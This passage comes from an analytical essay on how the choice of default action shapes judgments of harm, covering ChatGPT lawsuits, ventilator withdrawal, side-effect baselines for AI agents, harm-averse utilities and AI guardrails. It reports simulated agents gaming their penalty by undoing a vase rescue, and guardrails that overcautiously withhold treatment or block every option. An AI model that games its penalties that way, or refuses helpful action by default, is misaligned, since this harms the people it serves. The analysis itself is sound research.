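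In the filing, OpenAI also responds to the husband of one victim, who had relied on the therapist's duty, by saying that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that the company told the court it should not be held to the standard that requires therapists to warn authorities about credible threats. The parties disagree about whether the *Tarasoff* exception extends to a company whose users confide in its product. If it does, protecting the victims becomes the default, but if neither it nor any other duty applies, the general rule leaves silence as the default.

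One argument against holding OpenAI to a therapist's duty to warn is that it has no professional training in assessing patients and has far more users than any therapist has patients, so even a low rate of mistaken reports could send the police to many people who pose no danger. The plaintiffs, however, allege that the company had already found this account and that its own staff had judged the threat credible, so their case doesn't rest on a duty to read every conversation. If that is true, much of the work of looking for threats had already been done. But if liability depended only on what a company had found, companies would have a reason to look less carefully, which is why the "should determine" part of the therapist's duty matters.

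By early December 2026, the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports an order that concerned only whether the chat logs should be public. The judge ordered their release with limited redactions and called ChatGPT's responses to the shooter "a central issue in these cases".

Those responses matter because British Columbia also alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent thinking. That claim concerns what the system did, so it doesn't require treating a call to the police as the default. Even if OpenAI had no duty to tell anyone, a court could compare ChatGPT's replies with a refusal to discuss the subject. The plaintiffs would still have to show that different replies would have changed what the shooter chose to do.

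## Stopping help that has already begun

When an agent has not yet helped, as with the stranger at the bedside or the assistant that stays silent, doing nothing means not starting. Once an agent is helping, "do nothing" can mean never having started, taking no further action, or carrying on as before. Any of these could serve as the default action, and choosing a different one can reverse the verdict on whether the agent has done harm.

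### Three ways of doing nothing with a ventilator

Suppose a patient cannot breathe unaided, would recover after a week on a ventilator, and wants the treatment. Let C = 1 if someone connects the patient and K = 1 if the ventilation then continues for the whole week. The patient lives (Y = 1) only if both happen, so

Y = C × K.

If a doctor never connects the patient to the ventilator, C is 0. If the doctor connects the patient and later disconnects them, C is 1 and K is 0. The patient dies in both cases, and also dies if a stranger turns the ventilator off, which the model represents with the same values as the doctor disconnecting the patient.

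The verdict also depends on how the ventilation works. A doctor may have to squeeze a bag by hand, or a machine may run unattended, which we can assume it would do for the full week. If living has a utility of 1 and dying 0, and nobody else would have treated the patient, the default-action definition gives these amounts of harm:

| Conduct | Default: never having started | Default: no further action | Default: carrying on |
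|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor never connects the patient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctor stops squeezing the bag | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Doctor switches off the machine | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stranger switches off the machine | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The stranger does harm on every reading of "do nothing", because the machine would keep running if the stranger had never acted, did nothing more or carried on as before. The doctor who never connects the patient does harm only if the default is to treat, just like the doctor who withholds a drug. So the ambiguity in "do nothing" changes the verdict only for the doctor who ends their own help.

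Never having started is a poor default for judging that doctor, even though the patient ends up no worse off than if the doctor had stayed away. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, describes a lifeguard who hauls a drowning swimmer ashore and then throws the swimmer back into the water. The swimmer would have drowned without the lifeguard, so this default absurdly implies that the lifeguard did no harm.

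A default of carrying on has the opposite fault. In a case that Bronner takes from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, a Dutch boy plugs a cracking dike with his finger. Nobody comes, and after many hours he leaves, bored and hungry. The dike bursts and many people drown. If the default is to carry on, the boy harmed everyone who drowned, and he would have done less harm by never trying to help. Bronner thinks it is clear that the boy merely allowed the flood.

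A default utility doesn't distinguish the doctor from the stranger either, because it is assigned to the patient. Even if we raised it from 0 to 1 once the patient was connected and could expect to keep the ventilator, switching off the machine would do the same harm whoever did it.

### Ending one's own help and ending someone else's

Doctors sometimes turn off a ventilator at the patient's request, and the usual view is that they let the patient die. Critics reply that a malicious intruder who turned it off would surely kill the patient, and that the doctor performs the same act. Bronner accepts that in both cases the patient would have lived if the ventilator had been left on, which is all that a but-for comparison can show. But he answers that the doctor stops providing treatment, whereas the intruder prevents someone else from providing it.

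McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, looks for the empirical criteria behind such judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three factors from his paper: whether the person who ends the aid also provided it, whether the aid is self-sustaining or requires more from that person, and whether it is already operative. On his account, people who withdraw aid merely allow harm if they provided it themselves and it is either not self-sustaining or not yet operative; otherwise they do harm.

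His example is a person who jumps from a burning building. A firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath, and the jumper's enemy takes it away. The enemy does harm, because the net was the firefighter's. If the firefighter moves the net to catch other people, the firefighter merely allows the jumper's death, because the net had not yet caught anyone.

The two-variable ventilator model can't represent these factors because it has no time steps and doesn't record who did what. We can add time by letting Vₜ = 1 if the patient is receiving ventilation at time t, Rₜ = 1 if someone switches off the machine, and Hₜ = 1 if the doctor squeezes the bag. The equations are

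Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ × (1 − Rₜ) for the machine

Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ × Hₜ for the bag.

We test whether the aid is self-sustaining by setting all the doctor's later actions to 0 and checking whether the ventilation continues. It continues with the machine but not with the bag. We test whether the aid is operative by removing it from the past and checking whether the person would already have died. The ventilated patient would already have died, but the jumper would still be in the air.

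The equations cannot show who provided the aid. Each action needs a label naming the agent who controls it, so that we can check whether the same agent connected and disconnected the patient. A rule for choosing defaults could then use these labels, for example by letting people stop help they are providing but not help provided by someone else.

Even these labels may not be enough. Bronner mentions a doctor who withdraws treatment that colleagues started, monitored and adjusted. Like the intruder, this doctor may be preventing others from helping. McMahan allows that one person can act on behalf of another or as part of a team, but then the model also has to record who has authority to act for whom.

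Ownership raises a similar difficulty. Persson and Savulescu, in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), point out that McMahan does not count aid as self-sustaining if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, even when the provider doesn't have to do anything more. A machine that runs unattended might then count as aid that requires more from its owner. They object that resources "properly belong" to people who may rightfully use them, so a classification that was supposed to be neutral depends on a moral judgment. This seems right. A programmer could add an ownership label, but would first have to decide who was entitled to the machine.

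Persson and Savulescu instead ask what would have happened if the agent had made no decision. This is close to a default of no further action, and it leads them to classify switching off a life-support machine as causing death. They don't conclude that switching it off is wrong. They think it would be absurd if people could never permissibly withdraw aid that they could permissibly have refused to give.

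The test gives an odd result when the helper's body is the life support. If someone has connected a dying person to their body, taking no further action means staying connected, possibly for months. Disconnecting then does harm of 1 by the default-action definition, even though staying connected is the more burdensome option for the helper. McMahan would call this letting the person die. A model in which "no action" never burdens the agent would leave out the reason for his verdict.

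### Three baselines for limiting side effects

Designers of artificial agents have the same problem when they try to limit side effects. A robot that carries a box across a room should not break vases on the way, but nobody can list everything it should leave alone. One method gives the agent a reward for its task and subtracts a penalty for changing its surroundings:

total reward = r − β × d(s; s′).

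Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the environment and s′ is a baseline state. d measures how far s is from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline has a similar role to the default in a definition of harm, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this research uses it to measure impact, not to judge how well the agent performed. The penalty can therefore apply to improvements as well as losses.

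*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three such baselines on simulated agents in small grid worlds. The comparison comes from a later revision of the paper, which draws on work published in 2019.

The starting-state baseline is the environment as it was when the agent began, so the agent can be penalised for changes that other people make. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and can get there just as quickly with or without touching the sushi. But eating the sushi is irreversible, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues tried three distance measures. The agent removed the dish under the two that count lost opportunities to reach other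 states or goals. Under the third, the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to gain by interfering.

The inaction baseline is the state the environment would have reached if the agent had never done anything, which corresponds to never having started helping. The person would still eat the sushi in that case, so the agent has no reason to interfere. The baseline causes a problem when a vase will fall off the end of a belt and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, but the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline.

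Suppose the agent earns 50 points for rescuing the vase, loses 2 points for every step on which the vase differs from the baseline, and has 20 steps. (The penalty is invented, but the other figures come from the experiment.) If the agent rescues the vase at once and leaves it safe, it scores 50 − 40 = 10. If it collects the reward and then puts the vase back, so that the vase breaks and only 5 steps count, it scores 50 − 10 = 40. Krakovna and colleagues call undoing the rescue in this way offsetting, and their agents did it under several versions of the penalty. The lifeguard who throws the swimmer back does the same thing. If the default is never having started the rescue, the default-action definition of harm would not reward the agent for breaking the vase, but it would not count the breakage as harm either.

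The stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues credit to Turner and colleagues, is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The default is therefore no further action, and the comparison starts afresh at every step. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the next baseline also contains a safe vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. All the penalties with this baseline passed the vase test.

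A simple stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects, though. If an agent places a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen from both the actual state and the baseline if the agent did nothing more, and compare the two futures.

### When suddenly doing nothing is dangerous

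Looking ahead does not help if doing nothing would be a disaster. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. To measure the harm, we can give the passenger a utility of 1 for a normal journey, 0.9 with spilled coffee and 0 after a crash. Spilling the coffee does no harm and has a benefit of 0.9 if the default is no further action, but it does harm of 0.1 if the default is to keep following the road.

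Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a better baseline for the car is to keep following the road, which amounts to carrying on as before, but they say such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general. The inaction baseline doesn't avoid the problem. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, in which case the car would also crash if the agent had never acted.

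They also show that undoing one's own actions is sometimes desirable. For example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. With stepwise inaction and a simulated future, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it, so it has no reason to close it. Lindner and colleagues propose that agents should undo changes that were only a means to the task, such as the open door, but not the results the task was for, such as the rescued vase. They conclude that this requires a new baseline. The distinction also fits the ventilator, because the breathing tube is a means to the patient's recovery, and removing it defeats the purpose of the treatment only if the patient has not yet recovered.

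Later designs still use the stepwise inaction baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it partly because it gives no penalty for not acting. That is convenient for an agent crossing a room, but it would let a robot stop squeezing a patient's breathing bag without a penalty for the death that follows.

### Withdrawing a service that people rely on

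Help can also change what people do for themselves. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that reversing changes made long ago may do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions based on them. The warning is about agents that try to return to an inaction baseline, but it applies equally to a company that closes a service.

Suppose an AI service monitors the blood sugar of people with diabetes overnight and wakes them if it falls dangerously low. Before subscribing, the users had ordinary bedside alarms, which they have since given away. On 100 dangerous nights, the service would wake a user in time on 95. An ordinary alarm would do so on 90 of those nights, and the user would wake unaided on 50 of those 90. Waking in time has a utility of 1, and failing to wake has a utility of 0. The company can end the service overnight, or give enough notice for everyone to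 buy a new alarm. With these invented numbers, the expected harm on a dangerous night is:

| Default | Service ends without notice | Service ends after notice |
|---|---|---|
| Never having offered the service | 0.40 | 0 |
| No further action | 0 | 0 |
| Carrying on | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The harm is 0 when the default is no further action, because the service, like the hand-squeezed bag, stops when the company stops working on it. The 0.40 in the first row comes entirely from the users' reliance on the service. If they had never owned alarms, ending the service without notice would leave them as they would have been without it, and that harm would also be 0. But they gave up their alarms because of the service, so the company cannot return them to their old position just by ending it.

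This is a good reason for the default to change as people come to rely on a service. At first, the company can reasonably treat stopping at any time as its default. Once users have given up their alternatives, a better default is to continue until they have had time to replace them. Ending the service without notice then causes a harm of 0.40, while ending it after notice causes none. This default also avoids turning every offer of help into a permanent commitment, as a default of continuing indefinitely would.

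McMahan's three factors alone would not produce this result. The company provided the service and has to keep working to maintain it, so by those factors it merely allows whatever follows. However, a fuller statement of his view from the 1993 paper, which Persson and Savulescu quote, adds that the agent must not be causally responsible for the person's need for aid. The company is partly responsible for its users' need, because they would still have alarms if it had never offered the service.

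A case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, which Woollard discusses in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, is harder to classify. A man regularly refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. Quinn counts this as allowing the death. That seems right if the neighbour had no other way to keep warm, but less so if the neighbour had cancelled a paid fuel delivery because the man always came.

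Dependence can also be physical. Persson and Savulescu imagine a drug to which a dying patient's body adapts so that withdrawing it causes death from shock, not from the disease. They think withdrawing the drug clearly causes the death, because it introduces a new cause. Like this patient, the diabetic users are more vulnerable than they were before the help began, but that is because they chose to give away their alarms. If the company had told them from the start to keep their alarms, the harm compared with never having offered the service would still be 0.40, but the company would have a better argument against measuring harm against that default.

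## What an agent does when it acts on the verdict

An agent that calculates expected harm before it acts might give harm extra weight when comparing options, or refuse any option whose expected harm is too high. The default then affects what happens to people, as well as how we describe it afterwards.

### The hurdle for leaving the default

Richens and colleagues start from the link between harm, benefit and average utility mentioned earlier:

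E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

where b is benefit, E is an average over all the ways things could turn out, and the other symbols are as before. The proof is short. In each possible case, benefit counts any gain over the default and harm counts any loss, so benefit minus harm is just the difference in utility. Averaging over the cases gives the equation.

An agent that maximises average utility is therefore indifferent to harm as such. It will add a unit of harm to an action if that also adds slightly more than a unit of benefit. To change this, Richens and colleagues replace U with what they call the harm-penalised utility:

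V = U − λh.

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. If λ is 0, the agent maximises average utility as before. If λ is positive, it will give up some average utility to avoid harm.

Combining the two equations gives the average score of any action:

E[V | a] = E[U | ā] + E[b | a] − (1 + λ) E[h | a].

The default neither harms nor benefits anyone compared with itself, so it scores E[U | ā]. The agent therefore leaves the default only if

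E[b | a] > (1 + λ) E[h | a].

With λ = 1, for example, an alternative has to do more than twice as much good as harm.

An agent faces no such hurdle when it stays with the default. Suppose it has two options, and let R be the ratio of expected benefit to expected harm in moving from the first to the second. If the first option is the default, the agent moves to the second only if R is above 1 + λ. If the second is the default, the benefits and harms of switching are reversed, and the agent keeps the second option unless R is below 1/(1 + λ). When R lies between these two values, the agent keeps whichever option is the default. For λ = 1, that range runs from a half to 2. When λ is 0, it shrinks to a single point, so the default affects what the agent does only because the agent is averse to harm.

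### A program that treats patients

Take a program that must decide whether to give treatment 2, which raises survival from 50% to 80%, when treatment 1 is not available. Of every 100 patients, treatment 2 saves 40 who would have died untreated and kills 10 who would have recovered. The ratio of benefit to harm is 4, so the default decides the matter once λ is above 3:

| Default | Score for withholding | Score for treatment 2 | When the program withholds |
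|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.1λ | λ above 3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.5 − 0.4λ | 0.8 | Never |

With λ = 4 and no treatment as the default, the program lets 50 patients in 100 die, when it could have limited the deaths to 20. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* warned of this kind of result. The result also supports the objection in *Quantifying Harm* that this default makes withholding preferable to treatment 2. An agent can give some weight to benefits and still reach that conclusion, as long as it counts a death from the drug as more than four times as bad as a death that the drug would have prevented.

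Values of λ above 3 are plausible. Richens and colleagues try λ = 10 and λ = 100 in a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They say a fairly large value is appropriate in medicine, where the expected benefit must be much greater than the harm. Harm aversion looks sensible in that model, because a dose can do 90% less harm than the most effective one while losing only 2% of the effect. Setting λ = 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 mg to 17.3 mg a day.

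But these figures measure harm against a default dose of zero. If the default were 19.3 mg, the most effective dose, the agent would never lower it, however large λ was, because no other dose has higher average utility or causes less harm. In general, an agent with any degree of harm aversion will take the default if the default has the highest average utility.

Richens and colleagues prove that maximising V never leads to a needlessly harmful choice, whatever the default. The proof is correct, but the result protects patients less than it may seem to. If the default is no treatment, no action can do less harm than withholding treatment, so withholding it is never needlessly harmful, even when 30 more patients in every 100 die as a result.

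The default matters even more when nobody knows how the treatments work. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent using the upper bound on harm will never accept too much harm for the benefit. That bound is 0.20 for either treatment, so each scores 0.8 − 0.2λ, and the program withholds both once λ exceeds 1.5, even though treatment 1 never kills anyone. The uncertainty counts only against leaving the default, so when treatment is the default, the same caution makes withholding look worse and the program treats.

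An agent that uses a default utility may behave differently again. *Quantifying Harm* proposes minimising expected harm, sometimes after adjusting the probabilities, without adding harm to a separate measure of welfare. If the patient's default is survival and treatment 2 is the only alternative to withholding treatment, withholding has an expected harm of 0.40 and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.20, so the agent treats. If the default is death, both figures are 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer saving the patient, even with a drug that has no side effects.

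### The assistant that could gain Alice $10

Harm aversion can also improve on other ways of making an agent cautious. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 in the stock market. Her return will be $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100, so she may lose money. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment, and it finds three things it could do:

- multiply the investment, and so the return, by any number up to 20
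- make a clever trade that Alice doesn't know about, which adds $10 to her return for certain
- cancel the investment and give her back $80.

An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. The usual remedy is to penalise variance, but a risk-averse assistant never chooses the trade. It enlarges the investment when its risk aversion is low and cancels the investment when its risk aversion is higher. The trade does not affect the market's ups and downs, but this assistant still counts them against the trade.

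A harm-averse assistant, whose default is to leave the investment alone, does better. Multiplying by 20 has an expected benefit of about $2,058 and an expected harm of about $158, so the assistant still gambles if λ is below about 12. If λ is higher, it makes the trade, which has a benefit of $10 and no harm.

By this default, leaving Alice's money alone is harmless too. But if the default is to make the trade, perhaps because Alice pays for an assistant that finds such opportunities, leaving the money alone does her $10 of harm. Changing the default barely affects what this assistant does. Nobody loses by the trade, so it involves no harm for λ to magnify, and the assistant prefers it to doing nothing under either default. With the second default, the assistant stops gambling at a λ of about 11.8 instead of 11.9.

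The default would matter if the assistant's only instruction were to do no harm. The assistant could ignore the trade under the first default but would have to make it under the second. Many safety measures also rule out harmful actions and leave the choice among the rest to something else.

### Filters that block harmful actions

Suppose a hospital adds a filter that blocks any action with an expected harm above 0.05. For the two treatments and for withholding both, it gives these results:

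| Default | Withholding treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Allowed (0) | Allowed (0) | Blocked (0.10) |
| Treatment 1 | Blocked (0.30) | Allowed (0) | Blocked (0.16) |
| Treatment 2 | Blocked (0.40) | Blocked (0.16) | Allowed (0) |

Withholding treatment always passes the filter when the default is no treatment, even if the treatment would save everyone. Treatment 2 fails, and would fail even if it saved every non-allergic patient who would otherwise have died of something much worse, because benefits don't affect the result. The filter would also stop an assistant from sending the scam warnings discussed earlier if silence were the default, because the needless alarms do 0.08 of harm.

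When the default is treatment 1, the filter blocks withholding treatment, as most people would want. But if the hospital runs out of treatment 1, the filter blocks every remaining option. The filter can block every option only when the default is unavailable, because an available default has a harm of 0 and so always passes.

But if the filter blocks everything and the program waits for an allowed action, the patient goes untreated, which has the highest expected harm of the remaining options. A better rule when no option passes would be to choose the least harmful one, which here is treatment 2, or to call a doctor, though that is only safe if one can come in time. So even a hospital that has chosen a good default for the filter needs to decide what the program does when everything is blocked, and that fallback can amount to withholding treatment.

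### Guardrails for powerful agents

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail for AI systems far more capable than a program that chooses between two drugs. The guardrail rejects an action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. They treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and deliberately leave its definition open so that their method could use the definitions of Richens and colleagues, Beckers and colleagues, or someone else.

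Because the definition of harm is left open, the guardrail uses whatever default someone has put into it. Bengio and colleagues describe one possibility, a fixed specification of which states of the world are harmful. If a patient's death is such a state, the probability of harm is 0.5 for withholding treatment and 0.2 for either treatment, and a threshold of 0.05 rejects all three options. If harm means dying when one would have lived untreated, the probabilities are 0 for withholding, 0 for treatment 1 and 0.10 for treatment 2. The guardrail then accepts withholding, the option with the most deaths. Developers could use data about harm instead of writing a definition, but the default would then depend on how people had labelled the examples.

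The guardrail also accounts for uncertainty about which theory of the world is correct. Averaging the theories' predictions might underestimate the danger, so the guardrail gives special attention to plausible theories that predict a high probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such a theory gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

When the default is to give no treatment, this caution has the same effect on treatment 1 as the upper bound considered above. Treatment 1 actually harms no one, but a theory on which it harms 20 patients in 100 fits the survival rates equally well, and more trials of the same kind could not distinguish the two. If the guardrail acts on the pessimistic theory, it rejects the treatment. The same caution never counts against withholding treatment, because every theory assigns withholding a harm of 0.

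Bengio and colleagues tested several versions of a guardrail in a simulated game. An agent chooses repeatedly among 10 actions with uncertain rewards, and the game "explodes" if a reward is too high. If the guardrail rejects all 10 actions, the episode ends. The most conservative settings rejected almost everything, which led to few explosions and little reward. Stopping is perfectly safe in this game because only an action can cause an explosion. A hospital guardrail would need a test in which patients could also die because the guardrail rejected an action.

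They list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. The mentor would, in effect, give the agent a default action other than doing nothing. That would help with a program that has forgotten how to treat patients, provided that the mentor treats them.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar role for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI system would cause various harms, then allow or block the action according to people's tolerance for risk. It could also withhold its own predictions if publishing them would influence the world in unacceptable ways, for example by swaying an election.

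A system that checks proposed actions has nothing to check when an agent fails to propose a rescue or a warning. This limitation is reasonable for the dangers that most concern Bengio and colleagues, such as people losing control of powerful AI. Refusing to help someone build a weapon does little harm, and stopping an agent that may be out of control is nearly always safer than letting it continue. But this reasoning doesn't apply to an agent already running a hospital ward, where stopping can itself be a disaster, or to a predictor that withholds a prediction that would have served as a warning.

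### The dispute in precision medicine

Statisticians have debated the same weighting of harm in precision medicine, which fits treatments to individual patients. The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* describes the main positions. Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule, which is to treat if and only if treatment improves the average outcome. Sarvet and Stensrud agree, and extend the rule to cases with more than two treatments or outcomes. Mueller and Pearl think doctors should also consider how many patients a treatment would kill and how many it would save. They don't state an exact rule, but their remarks suggest treating only if the probability of benefit exceeds 1 + λ times the probability of harm. *Quantifying Harm* notes that this is the rule of Richens and colleagues with no treatment as the default.

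Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, also give harm extra weight. They interpret "do no harm" to mean that killing a patient who would have survived is worse than failing to save one who would have died. In their scheme, treating someone who needs the treatment gains a certain amount of utility, treating someone whom it kills loses a larger amount, and treating anyone costs a fixed amount. If the gain is 1, the loss is 1 + λ and the cost is zero, treating everyone instead of nobody is worth

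0.3 − λ × (share of patients harmed)

for a treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80%.

Since data can't reveal the share of patients harmed, Ben-Michael and colleagues look for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to another policy. That other policy could be treating nobody, treating everyone, or an ideal policy based on full knowledge of the missing shares.

This adds a second default to the one in the utilities. Compared with treating nobody, the worst case for treatment is that it harms 20 patients in 100, which makes it a bad choice once λ exceeds 1.5. Compared with treating everyone, withholding could lose 0.3, whereas treating can't lose anything. Compared with the ideal policy, treating could lose 0.2λ − 0.3 and withholding could lose 0.3, so the two are equal at λ = 3. The same utilities and data thus give three different rules:

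| Comparison policy | When the agent withholds treatment |
|---|---|
| Treat nobody | λ above 1.5 |
| Ideal policy | λ above 3 |
| Treat everyone | Never |

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in real medical data on right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, in patients who may have high blood pressure in the lungs. The rules they derived for when to use it varied substantially with both the weight given to harm and the policy used for comparison. They present this as a trade-off between limiting how many patients the procedure might harm and limiting how many the doctors might fail to save. That is fair, but a hospital would still have to choose a policy.

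### Two games of Russian roulette

*The Application Matters*, a blog post about medical ethics and statistics, uses an example to argue against giving harm extra weight. Someone must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun that holds one bullet, but may switch to a seven-chamber gun that also holds one. Switching lowers the chance of death from 1 in 6 to 1 in 7, so it seems obvious that the player should switch.

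The post assumes that the outcomes with the two guns are independent. The chance that a player would die with the old gun but live with the new one is then 1/6 × 6/7, or 6/42, and the chance of the reverse is 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42. If the old gun is the default, these are the expected benefit and harm of switching. A harm-averse agent switches only if 6 is greater than (1 + λ) × 5, so it refuses the safer gun once λ exceeds 0.2. The post gives a death from switching twice as much weight as a life saved, which corresponds to λ = 1.

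If the seven-chamber gun is the default, going back to the old gun has an expected benefit of 5/42 and an expected harm of 6/42, so the agent never goes back. The bullets, the guns and the chances of death are the same as before. Whether the agent picks the safer gun depends on which one it started with.

The result also depends on the assumption that whether a player would die with one gun is independent of whether they would die with the other, which nobody could test. The death rates are 1 in 6 with the old gun and 1 in 7 with the new one, whether or not this assumption holds. If everyone who would die with the new gun would also have died with the old one, switching harms nobody, and the agent switches however large λ is. If no player would die with both guns, switching has a 7/42 chance of saving a player and a 6/42 chance of killing one, and the agent refuses once λ exceeds about 0.17.

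An agent that always takes the current standard as its default could also reject a series of small improvements that it would have accepted all at once. With λ = 1 and a six-chamber gun as the default, the agent accepts a gun with 12 chambers, because the benefit is 11/72 and the harm is 5/72. But if someone offers it one more chamber at a time, it refuses the first step and would refuse each later one too. Medicine often advances through small improvements, so this problem seems a more serious objection than the roulette example itself.

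### Reasons to give harm extra weight

*The Application Matters* quotes a reply by Koch and co-authors that the same choice can be reasonable in other settings. A physician might prefer standard care to a slightly better alternative in order to avoid causing bad outcomes. Koch and co-authors hold that a utility function expresses the decision-maker's preferences, so an intuition about guns need not apply to medicine.

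According to the post, "first, do no harm" is weak support for such preferences. The phrase isn't in the Hippocratic Oath, and a historical study cited in the post traces it to the seventeenth-century physician Thomas Sydenham. Taken literally, it would forbid every effective drug. A related passage in the Hippocratic writings tells physicians "to help, or at least to do no harm", which the post interprets as a commitment to the individual patient rather than a formula for choosing treatments. In modern practice, the patient should help weigh the risks.

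This is a good argument against letting a physician or a program set λ for everyone, but it also suggests that λ is legitimate when the patient is the one who cares about the difference. Richens and colleagues make this point about Alice, who may mind losing money through her assistant's interference more than losing it in the market. If she does, an assistant that ignores the difference is not serving her.

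An agent's estimates can also be wrong. If many doctors have used a standard treatment for years and the only evidence for its replacement is a program's own prediction, it makes sense to require more than a slight expected improvement before switching. This justifies a hurdle only when people know more about the default than about the alternative. It doesn't justify refusing the seven-chamber gun, whose risk we know exactly, or treating "do nothing" as the default when we already know that half the patients will die.

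Another reason to give harm extra weight is that some benefits don't seem to justify harm at all. *Quantifying Harm* discusses Billy, a healthy man walking past a hospital where five patients will die unless they each receive a different organ. Killing Billy would save all five. According to the paper, if each person's default is to continue in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody.

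The second half of that verdict is doubtful. The five patients are alive, so death is worse than the stated default, and taking Billy's organs would have prevented their deaths. Leaving Billy alone therefore harms all five under the definition in *Quantifying Harm*. To avoid this, we have to set the patients' default to death, the outcome they are heading for, as we did for the stranger's patient.

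If the default action is to leave Billy alone, we get the expected verdict, but the agent spares him only if λ is large enough. If we add up harm and benefit across people, killing Billy has a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1, so λ must be at least 4. Any agent with a λ that high would also withhold treatment 2, which saves only four patients for each one it kills.

The two cases differ in who bears the risk. Judged beforehand, treatment 2 raises each patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80%, so a patient could reasonably agree to it, whereas Billy has nothing to gain. *Quantifying Harm* suggests adding a penalty when harm falls disproportionately on an identifiable group, and allows that Billy by himself could be such a group. With this penalty, an agent with a low λ could give treatment 2 and still leave Billy alone. Patients allergic to treatment 2 would be an identifiable group only if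 a test could find them in advance. The agent could then treat the other 80 patients in 100 and leave those 20 untreated, and 90 of the 100 would live.

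## Duty, custom and expectation as sources of the default

Clinical guidelines set the default for the doctor who withheld a drug, custom set it for the waiter's tip, and possession set it for the lottery winner. Such sources usually support the same default. When guidelines require a drug, most doctors give it and patients expect to get it, so we need a case in which duty, custom and expectation conflict to find out which of them turns an omission into harm.

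### A beach where lifeguards ignore swimmers

A town pays lifeguards to watch its beach, and their contract requires them to go in after anyone in difficulty. In practice they look at their phones, and they help only one in ten of the swimmers who need it. A visitor sees the lifeguard's chair, goes for a swim and gets cramp. The lifeguard notices but stays put, and so does a sunbather who swims well. The visitor drowns, although either of them could have saved her. If surviving has a utility of 1 and drowning 0, the harm depends on where we get the default:

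| Source of the default | Default | Harm by the lifeguard | Harm by the sunbather |
|---|---|---|---|
| What usually happens | The lifeguard goes in one time in ten, the sunbather never | 0.1 | 0 |
| What the contract requires | The lifeguard goes in, the sunbather need not | 1 | 0 |
| What the visitor is entitled to expect | She survives | 1 | 1 |
| What the visitor had before | She is alive and well | 1 | 1 |

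The top two rows use default actions. The others use default utilities, so they can't distinguish the lifeguard from the sunbather.

The figure of 0.1 comes from treating the lifeguards' habits as a default that involves chance. If we took their most common response as the default instead, the harm would be 0. Either way, the more swimmers the lifeguards neglect, the less harm each case of neglect does, which seems to rule out custom as the only source. But custom matters for the tip, since no contract entitles the American waiter to one. We could reconcile the two cases by letting custom create a default where no duty applies, but never cancel a duty. That would require a reason, beyond how often people do something, for treating generous habits differently from neglectful ones.

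Taking the default from the contract seems to give the right verdict on both people. But the contract is an agreement with the town, and the visitor has never seen it. Suppose the town rewrote it so that lifeguards only had to keep dogs off the sand, but left the chair and the flags in place. The default would then be to stay put, and the harm attributed to the lifeguard would fall to 0. Yet the visitor relied on the chair, not the contract, and would have relied on it just as much after the change.

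To expect something can mean to predict it or to have a claim to it. A local who knows the lifeguards' habits predicts that nobody will come, but seems to have as good a claim to rescue as the visitor. If predictions set the default, a lifeguard who doesn't come harms the visitor but does little or no harm to the local. Beckers and colleagues seem to mean a claim when they deny that Robin is "entitled to expect" golf clubs. But the loyal caddy's default rests only on past gifts, which are mainly a reason to predict more gifts.

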